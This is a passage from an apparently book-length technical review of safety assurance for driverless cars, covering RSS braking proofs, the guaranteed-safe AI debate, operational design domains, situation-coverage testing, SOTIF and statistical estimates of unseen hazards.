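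Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a following car that responds this way whenever the gap becomes too short will never hit the car ahead. When several cars are nearby, the software calculates its highest permitted acceleration with respect to each and obeys the lowest limit. If every driver kept to the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, *A* = 2, *b* = 4 and *c* = 6. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 33.3, or 32.0 metres. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² rather than 6, as many cars can on a dry road, it stops in 25 metres instead of 33.3, so the follower needs a gap of 40.4 metres but has only 32.0. If the follower accelerates while responding and then brakes at only 4 m/s², as the rule permits, it hits the stationary leader at 8.2 metres per second, or 18 miles an hour. If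 it brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it stops 10 metres behind the leader.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the leader brakes harder than *c*, and that the follower cannot determine how good the leader's brakes are. Raising *c* makes the assumption safer but slows traffic. With no limit on *c*, the follower must treat the leader as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows to 65.4 metres. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,900 of them an hour with the shorter gap and 1,000 with the longer one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. That seems right, since choosing *c* means deciding how much traffic a city should give up to protect people from rare hard braking, which can't be worked out mathematically.

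*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) treats such rules as pairs of assumptions and guarantees, and describes RSS as more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive safely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X to prove that the car-following rules prevent collisions, then turns the model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof. It also uses monitors derived from the model to measure how closely simulated cars match it. This narrows the gap between model and program, but it doesn't ensure that real drivers will brake more gently than *c*.

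### New foundations for autonomy

Harel and colleagues doubt that engineers can build the next generation of autonomous systems just by adding sensors or richer test cases to methods that work for well-defined tasks, such as following another car in one lane. One reason is that these systems will have conflicting goals. In their example, the owner of a chemical plant may want a delivery vehicle to pass a stop sign, carefully, when a delivery is very urgent, while the manufacturer may have programmed it to always obey the law to limit its own liability. Until somebody settles the disagreement, there is no specification that engineers can prove the software meets.

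Such systems will also meet kinds of objects and events that did not exist when engineers designed them, and people who are neither their users nor their operators. For example, a worker who drops a contact lens that a delivery vehicle can't see needs a way to stop the vehicle at once. Some systems will change their own goals and planning methods as they learn, so a proof about an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

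Harel and colleagues want engineers to be able to assure customers and regulators that a system will behave safely even in dangerous situations that no one has thought of. They call for a shared public foundation for this work, which they name autonomics, and they list three main challenges for it:

- specifying behaviour when the environment is unpredictable
- analysing behaviour faithfully in environments full of people, objects and other systems
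- building systems that combine conventional software models with machine learning

A proof meets their demand only when the unimagined situation happens to satisfy the proof's assumptions. For example, a strange road surface may still allow braking at 3.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and his sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend guarantees to AI in general. Their 2024 proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the model. The verifier may prove that a violation is impossible or set an upper limit on its probability.

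A driverless car is one of their examples. Its world model would be a set of scenarios including the weather, the car's components and the behaviour of other road users. Its specification would be a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. Outside the modelled scenarios, a backup system would keep the car within a smaller set of core rules, using weaker assumptions about the world.

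Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent. He adds that driverless cars have no formal guarantee against crashing, although companies have spent heavily on them.

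Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that using a world model only replaces one problem with another, because someone must then show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

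Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that in a world model these beliefs are at least written down. They also suggest allowing for error in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

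This bound is sound, but a useful guarantee requires a very accurate model. With ten steps a second and ε at one in a million, the guarantee for an hour's driving is only 96.5 per cent. A limit of one failure in a billion hours would require ε to be about 3 in 100 trillion. The bound is pessimistic, because most errors in a model don't cause a crash. Still, somebody has to establish ε from observation, and Butler and Finelli's arithmetic about testing applies to that too.

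*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, gives a fuller answer. It argues that a model needs to be accurate but doesn't need to be exact. For example, a model may specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof can rely on this if it is true. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that can really happen and some things that cannot.

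The two sides disagree most clearly about viruses. Dickson argues that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating an entire human body, with some 36 trillion cells, whereas one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. The reply proposes asking only whether any protein in the virus could get it into a human cell. Rejecting every sequence that might allow this would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

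Over-approximation can also force a vehicle to drive very slowly on the street. If a pedestrian is standing 2 metres from a taxi's path, and the model allows her to run into that path at any moment at 5 metres per second, she could be in the taxi's way 0.4 seconds later. Even if the taxi responds instantly and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it is guaranteed to stop short of her or to have already passed only if its speed is below 4.8 metres per second, about 11 miles an hour. It would have to drive this slowly past every bus stop. RSS avoids this by assuming that people behave reasonably, which lets the taxi move at a normal speed but means the guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who behaves unreasonably.

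One commenter below the reply dismissed the idea that anyone could build over-approximations tight enough to be useful. This objection is strong for pedestrians and stronger for conversation, and another commenter asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. The first commenter also said that monitoring the system in operation would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee is conditional and it makes sense to check whether the condition still holds.

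The reply concedes that the approach suits domains that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and is unpromising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. City driving involves many problems that depend on individual behaviour, such as guessing what a particular cyclist intends, and these are poor candidates for proof. Proof is better suited to the parts of driving that engineers can describe in terms of braking and distance.

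Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding this work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. Part of the original plan was to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the method needs. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting that team shortly before applications closed because it now expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon anyway as general AI models improved. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on mathematical tools and on applying them to cybersecurity. Dalrymple is now its technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, directs it.

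Better AI models may well make proofs easier to produce. Dickson had expected that, and argued that modelling the world and writing the specification would remain the hard parts. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, not to his objection, but the objection has less force in cybersecurity. Much of a program's environment there consists of other programs, and a prover can work directly on their code, which it cannot do with a physical condition such as a wet road.

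## How is operation restricted to situations that have been modelled?

Bounded situation modelling deals with the wet road by making it a decision for the developers. If they allow the taxi to drive on wet roads, they have to put "wet" on the list of road surfaces and test the taxi on it. If they don't, they have to keep the taxi off the street when it rains. The method has seven steps:

1. Choose the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, which form its ODD.
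2. Break them down into attributes, such as road surface, and list the values each can take.
3. Remove combinations of values that cannot occur.
4. Turn the remaining situations into scenarios by adding what everyone does over time.
5. Decide what counts as a pass in each scenario.
6. Test or analyse the vehicle in each.
7. Keep the vehicle from operating outside the ODD.

Developers go round this loop many times, because a failed test leads either to a repair or to a smaller ODD.

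### Writing the ODD down

An ODD often begins as a sentence such as "daytime driving on dry city streets", which does not specify whether a street is dry an hour after a shower or whether bus lanes count. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out a common hierarchy of attributes to make such statements precise. Its main branches are scenery (such as junctions and lanes), environmental conditions (such as rain and fog) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025), a British guide to applying the standard, adds examples and explains the grammar in more detail.

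Skoglund and colleagues point out that the existing standards typically rely on ordinary language, which makes them hard to connect to automated tests. They wrote an ODD based on ISO 34503 in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuring software. Shortened, part of it looks like this:

```
scenery {
  zone { region_or_state = "Sweden" }
  drivable_area {
    direction_of_travel = "right_hand_travel"
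    speed_limit = 15.0
  }
}
```

A separate template defines which entries are valid. It caps the speed limit at 30, so an engineer who typed 50 would get an error. It also requires a lane width between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and uses 2.7 if the engineer enters nothing. The direction of travel has no default because driving on the wrong side of the road is too serious a mistake to risk. Pkl then converts the ODD into a standard data format that simulators and test tools can read. Pkl can check that the entries obey the template, but not that the entered lane width matches the real lanes in the chosen part of Sweden.

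Skoglund and colleagues chose a restrictive ODD, which includes only what the engineer has listed. A permissive ODD includes everything except what the engineer has excluded. If the only road surfaces listed are "dry" and "wet", a restrictive ODD excludes ice even if nobody thought about it. A restrictive ODD is safer, but it only restricts the attributes it lists. If it has no attribute for road surface, an icy street can meet all its conditions.

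ASAM, an association that sets standards for vehicle development tools, has published OpenODD, a standard for exchanging these descriptions. An engineer can convert an ODD from a spreadsheet into other formats and back. The standard also covers a vehicle's current conditions, so a program could compare them with the ODD.

### Six layers

PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving, sorted the contents of a scene into layers. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) adapted the layers for cities in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*.

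| Layer | Motorway version | City version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road shape and surface | Roads, markings, signs and traffic lights |
| 2 | Signs, markings and other guidance | Buildings, trees, guardrails and street lamps |
| 3 | Roadworks and other temporary changes | The same, including fallen trees |
| 4 | Vehicles and other movable objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, footballs |
| 5 | Weather and time of day | Weather, lighting, wet or icy roads |
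| 6 | Digital maps and radio messages | Radio messages, state of the traffic lights |

The second layer changed most because a motorway has few roadside objects, while a city street has many that can hide a pedestrian or interfere with a sensor.

The first three layers stay fixed during a scenario and the other three can change. A tree therefore belongs in layer 2 while it stands beside the road, in layer 4 while it is falling, and in layer 3 once it lies across the lane. A traffic light is in layer 1, but its current colour is in layer 6. Engineers can leave layers out. A path planner may need only roads and traffic, whereas a test of the perception software also needs buildings and fog.

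The model contains only what an observer could physically detect. A pedestrian's position and speed are part of layer 4, but her intention to cross isn't part of any layer, so whoever writes the scenario has to decide what she does.

### Sixteen million situations

Suppose an ODD has 12 attributes, each with four possible values, such as dry, wet, snowy or icy for road surface. That gives 4¹², or 16,777,216, situations. Simulating each for one minute would take a single computer 32 years, but a thousand computers could finish in 12 days. With 20 attributes there would be 1.1 trillion situations, and the thousand computers would need about 2,100 years.

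Removing impossible combinations helps a little. If the attributes include temperature and precipitation, an engineer can rule out snowfall in the hottest temperature band, which removes a sixteenth of the list, or 1,048,576 situations. But some combinations only look impossible. An engineer might assume that bright sun rules out a wet road, and so delete situations that occur just after a shower, when low sun glares off the surface and a camera may struggle to see the lane markings.

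Pairwise testing reduces the list much further. It requires the tests to include every pair of values from different attributes, such as "wet" with "night", but not every combination of all 12 attributes. There are 66 ways to choose two attributes from 12, and each gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 1,056 pairs. Each test fixes a value for every attribute and so covers 66 pairs. At least 16 tests are necessary, because any two attributes have 16 pairs of values and each test covers only one of them. A standard mathematical construction covers every pair in 28 tests, which are also enough for 20 attributes.

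These 28 tests will expose any fault that occurs whenever two particular values are combined. For example, if the camera always loses the lane markings when the sun is low and the road is wet, at least one test will show it.

Pairwise testing can easily miss faults that need a combination of more than two values. The pedestrian stepped out in front of the taxi at night, on a wet road, between parked vans. Time of day, road surface, parked vehicles and type of road user are four attributes with 256 possible combinations, and 28 tests can include at most 28, or 11 per cent. For any three of these attributes, the tests can include at most 44 per cent of the combinations. Pairwise testing may also miss a fault that depends on timing, such as whether the pedestrian appears one second or two seconds before the taxi arrives, and it leaves out any value that nobody listed.

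### From a sentence to a test

A situation such as "wet road, night, parked vans, pedestrian" is too vague to run in a simulator. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes scenarios at three levels of detail and illustrates them with a car following a truck round a bend on a two-lane motorway.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, like the last sentence, which experts can discuss and change. A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and ranges. The lanes might be 3.5 to 3.75 metres wide, the bend might have a radius of 500 to 1,000 metres, and the gap between the vehicles might be 20 to 80 metres. The word "follows" becomes a condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car. Engineers can also state how often each value occurs, or how one variable depends on another. A concrete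 scenario gives every variable a single value, such as a lane width of 3.6 metres, a radius of 700 metres and a gap of 35 metres.

Testers can run only concrete scenarios, but every logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many of them. Testers can try typical values and the ends of each range. Menzel and colleagues observe that this is systematic but provides no way to judge how much testing is enough. For some logical scenarios, a proof can cover the whole range.

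Engineers then have to say what the car should do. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with criteria for passing and failing. "No collision" is an obvious but weak criterion, because a car that makes an emergency stop on an empty motorway would pass.

An ODD can't supply these criteria because it defines where a vehicle may drive, not what it must be able to do there. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), of the driverless-truck developer Torc Robotics, address this in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*. They list 21 behaviours: eight for motorways, eight for cities and five for freight depots. For each, they propose specifying what triggers it, when it starts and ends, what the vehicle has to detect, how to measure success, and which conditions make it harder. Engineers then combine each behaviour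 with the ODD's attributes to produce families of scenarios.

In one example, a truck on a three-lane motorway is preparing to change lanes at night, in rain, while another vehicle is cutting into the target lane. The two would collide in 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. To be allowed to change lanes, the truck must leave at least a minimum time to collision, keep its sideways acceleration within a limit, and settle in the middle of the new lane within three seconds. The minimum time rises in bad conditions, by 20 per cent in this example. A minimum of 2 seconds on a dry day would become 2.4 seconds here, so the truck would have to wait.

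The proposal makes the pass mark depend on the weather, which a list of situations alone doesn't do, but it also makes the list longer. Combining all 21 behaviours with 16.8 million situations would give 352 million combinations, though many would make no sense, such as docking at a depot while driving on a motorway. Shinde and colleagues also know of no published specification for the change from one behaviour to another, such as when a truck leaves the motorway for a city street.

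### A grid of boxes to tick

With so many possible tests, developers need to track which of the listed situations they have tested. Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but that doesn't work well here, because a program with separate plans for dry, wet and icy roads can pass a test of every line and still have no plan for snow. In *Situation coverage* (2015), Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed measuring coverage of the outside world instead. Situation coverage is the proportion of the listed situations that the tests have put the system into.

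The worked example is a simulated car at junctions. Roads may leave a junction only to the north, south, east or west, and at least one road must, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes. The car may meet another car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian. Requiring the car to meet each of these at each shape gives 15 × 4 = 60 items to cover. A weaker requirement, that the car try every shape and meet every type of road user in any combination, gives only 15 + 4 = 19.

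Suppose the car's software doesn't allow for the way a long lorry swings out when it turns. The grid requires a test with a lorry at a crossroads, where this fault could appear, but a test in which the lorry drives straight across would cover the same box without revealing it. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could cover all 60 boxes and still miss the fault. Each box rests on the assumption that the car will behave similarly, or at least fail similarly, in every situation the box covers.

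Coverage also depends on how the developer counts situations. A developer can easily count a lorry at a crossroads as covered because the simulated town contains both. Counting it only if the car met the lorry at the crossroads and had to react is harder but more informative.

A grid is easier to complete in a narrow domain. In *SCALOFT* (2025), Proma, Hodge and Alexander used one to test a simulated drone that surveys a mine. They chose five yes-or-no attributes: whether the route turns a corner, whether there is an obstacle on it, whether it passes close to a wall, whether the lights are on, and whether a person is present. That gives 32 situations, few enough to test them all.

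In total darkness, the drone used its depth camera to fly a short way and turn a corner, but then hit a bar. Developers of such a drone could give it better sensors, or they could exclude darkness from the operational design domain (ODD) and require the mine's operator to keep the lights on.

Even a mine varies in more ways than the 32 situations cover. The team's full model also includes dust, moisture, airflow, methane and the materials of the walls and floor, and has thousands of combinations. Proma and colleagues left these factors out to keep the first version manageable, so a score of 100 per cent on their grid would provide no evidence about dust.

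### Counting common situations more

A grid gives a rare situation the same weight as a common one. Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that this gives misleading results for learned perception software. Such software will always make some mistakes, so the important measure is how often it fails in service, which depends on the situations it encounters.

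He imagines a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and reports an accuracy of 94 per cent. Another reverses the numbers and reports 86 per cent. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the program would be correct 90.7 per cent of the time, so neither figure is right there.

Wiesbrock therefore describes an ODD as a probability model, which divides the domain into classes of situations and gives each a probability of occurring. In the example with 12 attributes, engineers would need to find 16.8 million probabilities to enter them all directly. He asks them only how often each value occurs, which is 48 numbers, and how some attributes depend on others, for example that it is usually warmer in summer. An algorithm calculates the rest. Testers then draw situations at random from the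 model, so common situations appear more often than rare ones. He demonstrates the modelling with a driverless train that has to detect obstacles near the track.

The model also gives a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose a detector may miss at most 1 per cent of obstacles and its developers expect it to miss half that. With a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a good detector and a 5 per cent chance of accepting a bad one, Wiesbrock's formula requires about 3,100 random tests. If the limit is one in a million, it requires about 32 million, which is the problem Butler and Finelli described. Simulation can supply that many tests, but then someone has to show that the detector fails as often on simulated images as on real ones.

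Developers who have already tested by grid or by pairs can reuse their results by weighting each one by how common its class is. Weighting the cats by 4/7 and the dogs by 3/7 gives 90.7 per cent for either tester's results. This works only if the failure rate is roughly the same throughout each class, and Wiesbrock admits that nobody can refine the classes far enough to be sure of that.

An average can also hide a failure that matters. In another of his examples, a detector is allowed to miss one person in 100 million. It misses dark-skinned people at twice that rate, but its average is within the limit because it misses light-skinned people far less often. He would require it to meet the limit for each group separately. Random testing can also overlook rare dangers. A situation with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not turn up in 3,100 random tests, but developers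 have to test it if it is listed in a grid. They need the probability model to estimate how often the system will fail, and the grid to look for faults in situations that seldom occur.

### Keeping the taxi inside its limits

All this testing is relevant only while the vehicle stays in its ODD. ISO 34503 explains how to define the ODD's limits, but ISO states that the standard does not cover how to monitor them. How well developers can enforce a limit depends on what the limit concerns.

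Limits on roads are the easiest to enforce. Developers mark the approved streets on a digital map, and the routing software plans trips using only those. This boundary, called a geofence, can exclude tram lines, steep hills or any junction that caused trouble in tests, and it can change with the time of day. But maps go out of date. If workers dig up a lane, the taxi has to detect the roadworks itself or receive a warning before it gets there.

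Weather rules are less reliable. An operator can suspend the service when forecasters expect snow, and sensors in the car can detect rain. Neither measure helps if a storm breaks when the taxi is twenty minutes from its destination. The weather limit therefore needs a margin, or the developers have to test the taxi in somewhat worse weather than the ODD allows.

The software has full control over the speed cap and can lower it to compensate for conditions it doesn't control. If the sensors detect obstacles at sixty metres and the car brakes at once, the condition from the braking proof allows up to 60 miles an hour on a dry road (*b* = 6), 42 on a wet road (*b* = 3) and 24 on ice (*b* = 1). Lowering the cap when the road gets wet can therefore keep the taxi in service, as long as the car detects the wet road and the engineers have measured *b* correctly.

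An operator cannot enforce an ODD's limits on what other people do. An ODD may state that no one walks on the motorway, and the law bans pedestrians there, but someone may still get out of a broken-down car.

### What restriction costs

Developers of a system that only keeps a car in its lane on a motorway have fairly few things to model. They have to consider bends, lane markings, weather, light and nearby vehicles, but not crossings, parked vans or children. If six attributes with four values each were enough, there would be 4,096 situations, and one computer could simulate all of them, for a minute each, in under three days. Menzel and colleagues mention an even narrower system, which drives only in a parking garage and whose developers may not need to consider weather.

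A robotaxi can exclude far fewer situations from its ODD than a motorway system, which can hand the car back to its driver at the exit. A robotaxi has no driver, so it has to be able to complete the whole trip through the city, which Shinde and colleagues describe as a mixture of very different road users who have to negotiate who goes first. Robotaxi developers can exclude night, rain or difficult streets, but they lose passengers each time.

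For this reason, small exclusions can affect many trips. Suppose developers exclude 5 per cent of a city's streets, scattered at random, and a typical trip uses 20 streets. The chance that all 20 are allowed is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the taxi would have to refuse or reroute nearly two trips in three. Detours would make many of these trips possible, but not those that start or end on an excluded street. To serve those passengers, the developers have to add the missing streets to the ODD. If the streets have a feature that the list of situations doesn't include, such as tram tracks, the developers also have to add an attribute, and each new attribute with four values makes the list four times as long.

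## How can anyone tell whether the list of situations is complete enough?

A developer adds tram tracks to a list of situations only after somebody has realised that they matter. A taxi may hit a cyclist at a wet junction because nobody ran that test, or because nobody put cyclists on the list. Both are coverage gaps, which are situations that can occur but that the developers left out of their model or did not test adequately. A grid of the listed situations shows which ones are untested, but it cannot show those that nobody listed.

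### What coverage scores measure

Developers often build their catalogue of scenarios from recordings of ordinary traffic. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two types of coverage for such catalogues. Type I is how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the recorded scenarios cover. Type II is how much of the recorded driving fits the categories in the catalogue.

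The Type I measure uses tags that describe the ODD, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside on the left". Every tag should occur at least *n* times with every category of scenario, such as a car cutting in. A pair of tag and category that has occurred *N* times scores min(*n*, *N*)/*n*, and the coverage is the average score over all pairs.

The researchers tried this on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways, and treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car. Ten categories and 18 tags give 180 pairs. Every pair occurred at least ten times, so coverage is 100 per cent for *n* = 10. For *n* = 100, nine pairs fall short, and counting them partially gives a coverage of 96.6 per cent. The rarest pair, a car changing lanes in front of another vehicle while a vehicle nearby moves to the right, occurred only 12 times.

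One Type II measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. This was about 75 per cent, and adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise it to 100. Another measure counts nearby vehicles that play no main part in any scenario. Some of these were only 15 metres ahead of the car, usually in a traffic jam, with one other vehicle in between. A vehicle two places ahead can start a pile-up, so leaving these vehicles out was a real omission.

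Type II scores are also easy to inflate. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a catalogue containing only "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" would cover every moment of every recording. They also distinguish the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. They leave measuring how much of that domain an ODD covers to future research.

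### Do higher scores find more faults?

A coverage score is useful to a tester if raising it exposes more faults. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, checked this by deliberately putting faults into a simulated car's software. The car drove through a randomly generated road network to a target, avoiding parked and moving cars. They described each map by three distances: from the start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Dividing each distance into six levels gave 216 combinations.

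They used seven faults that were easy to trigger, such as halving the distance at which the car could see road markings. A coverage-guided generator produced 20,000 random maps and ran only those that filled an empty box. A random generator ran every map it made and had the same computing time. The researchers repeated the comparison five times, with these average results:

| | Coverage-guided | Random |
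|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Boxes filled, out of 216 | about 170 | about 78 |
| Seeded faults found, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that exposed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

The coverage-guided generator filled more than twice as many boxes but found no fault that the random one missed. Its maps were slightly better at exposing faults, possibly because they had longer routes. The largest differences, 16 percentage points each, were for two faults that appear only when the car overtakes, which it does more often on a long trip. About a third of simulated runs had an accident even with no seeded fault, and the researchers could have attributed an accident to a fault that had not caused it. In a further set of runs, coverage explained only 17 per cent of the variation in how often the tests found faults.

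Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, used a coverage-guided generator that favoured the weather and junction situations it had used least. They expected it to do better when the faults were subtler. In the CARLA driving simulator, their car approached a T-junction at the same time as another vehicle. The car used one camera and a neural network to detect the other vehicle, and braked if that vehicle was close. In an earlier experiment, Tahir and Alexander had seeded crude faults, one of which made the car ignore anything more than 1 metre away instead of the normal 2.5 metres. Proma and Alexander set that distance to 1.5 metres and weakened two other faults in the same way.

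Random testing again produced more failures, with both the crude and the subtler faults. But with the distance fault, the coverage-guided tests recorded 27 failures, fewer than with no fault. Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple software and single camera may be responsible. Chance seems at least as likely, since braking later should not prevent crashes. The experiment also counted all failures together, whatever their kind, so a random generator could score well by repeatedly producing the same dangerous situation.

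Neither experiment included the kind of fault that coverage should be best at finding. Suppose a fault appears in every map in one of Hawkins and Alexander's 216 boxes, and in no other map. If that box is equally likely to be any of the 216, the coverage-guided tests would have had about an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault, and the random tests a 36 per cent chance. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against using coverage to find rare faults. They are better evidence against treating a high coverage score as proof of thorough testing, because the boxes may divide up situations in ways that have little to do with the faults.

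### Known and unknown hazards

The car industry's standard for this problem is ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. It applies when nothing has broken but the vehicle still behaves dangerously, because its requirements were incomplete or its technology has limits, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains. A camera dazzled by low sun is an example. The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. For the taxi, the areas might contain these scenarios:

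| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The taxi follows a van on a dry road | Low sun on a wet road hides the lane markings |
| Unknown | A circus leads an elephant across the road, and the taxi stops | A lorry's polished doors reflect the road, and the taxi doesn't detect the lorry |

Developers should make the known hazards acceptably rare by changing the system or restricting its use. They should also search for unknown hazards, so that fewer stay unknown. Once a tester has encountered the polished lorry, for example, it becomes a known hazard that engineers can work on.

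Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of each area represents a number of scenarios, not an amount of risk. Finding a thousand hazards that each occur once a century may reduce risk less than finding one that occurs every week. Developers cannot count the hazards that remain unknown, so the standard requires them to show by statistical testing that the risk from these is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating this risk. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", which leaves developers some freedom in deciding what to count.

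*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake that may brake for no reason. To be acceptable, it must do so no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers caused one every two million kilometres, then by the rule *n* ≈ 3/*p* testers would have to drive about six million kilometres without an unnecessary intervention. They would not need to list the causes in advance, because the test would also count interventions with unknown causes. However, they would need a separate calculation for every other kind of hazardous behaviour.

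### Estimating how much is still unseen

A fleet can estimate how often it will meet something new from what it has already met. Suppose it has recorded 10,000 encounters and sorted them into types, such as "cyclist passes on the right at a junction". Some types have occurred hundreds of times, and 200 have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is

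types seen exactly once / encounters = 200 / 10,000 = 2 per cent

This works because an encounter's type is missing from the other 9,999 only if it occurred exactly once in the record. That is true of 200 of the 10,000 encounters, so 2 per cent were new compared with all the others, and the next encounter should be about as likely to be new.

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018). *STADS* uses it to estimate the remaining risk when testers stop looking for bugs in a program. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the method's average squared error is at most about 0.618/*n*. For 10,000 encounters, the typical error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points. This is accurate enough to be useful when the estimate is 2 per cent, but not to confirm a rate of one in a million.

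At a rate of 2 per cent, a taxi that has 50 encounters a day would meet a new type about once a day. Most of these would be harmless, so developers may prefer to count new types of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, do this for software such as coding agents. A common mistake is to recalculate the estimate after every test and stop as soon as it looks low enough, which will sometimes be because of a lucky run. Their method avoids this by calculating an upper limit that stays valid, at a chosen level of confidence, no matter when the developer stops.

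Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, in which they had identified 538 types of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the probability of a new type was below 10 per cent. A taxi company would need a much lower limit, which would require many more tests.

The answer also depends on how finely people define the types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, studied data on everyday activities from wearable motion sensors. When they split the 14 activities in one dataset by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 types, and more of the data fell into types with few examples. They estimated that with still finer distinctions, about 95 per cent of real use would fall into types recorded fewer than five times. Merging types makes the unseen share look smaller. For example, if the taxi company classes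 everyone on foot as a "pedestrian", it will not count a man on stilts as a new type.

### Why a new city breaks the estimate

The Good-Turing calculation assumes that encounters are independent and that the next one comes from the same mix as those in the record. Ten encounters in one traffic jam are not independent, so they provide less information than ten on different days. Moving to a new city changes the mix. If a tenth of encounters in the new city involve trams and the old city had none, at least 10 per cent of encounters will at first be of new types, however low the estimate from the old city was.

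Li and colleagues can correct for some differences between the tests and later use. They weight each new type of failure by the probability of its circumstances in later use divided by their probability in the tests. If it rains during 30 per cent of driving in the new city and 10 per cent of the tests, a new type of failure in the rain counts three times. The correction works only if developers know these ratios and none exceeds a fixed limit. For trams, the ratio is 10 per cent divided by zero, so the correction can't be made and someone has to test with trams, either in the new city or on a track.

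### Heavy tails

In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Phil Koopman argued that driving around and fixing whatever goes wrong may stop making a car safer long before it is safe enough. If a few kinds of surprise account for most of those that remain, testers can find and fix them. But the distribution may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a very large number of kinds, each extremely rare, together account for a substantial share.

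For example, suppose dangerous surprises occur once every million miles in each of two cities. The first city has 20 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 20 million miles. The second has 50,000 kinds, each occurring once every 50 billion miles. In both cities, the developers drive 100 million miles and fix every kind they meet.

In the first city, the chance that a particular kind of surprise has not yet appeared is e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. The remaining surprises will occur about once every 150 million miles on average. In the second city, the developers will have met and fixed about 100 of the 50,000 kinds. The other 99.8 per cent remain, so the cars are hardly any safer than when testing began.

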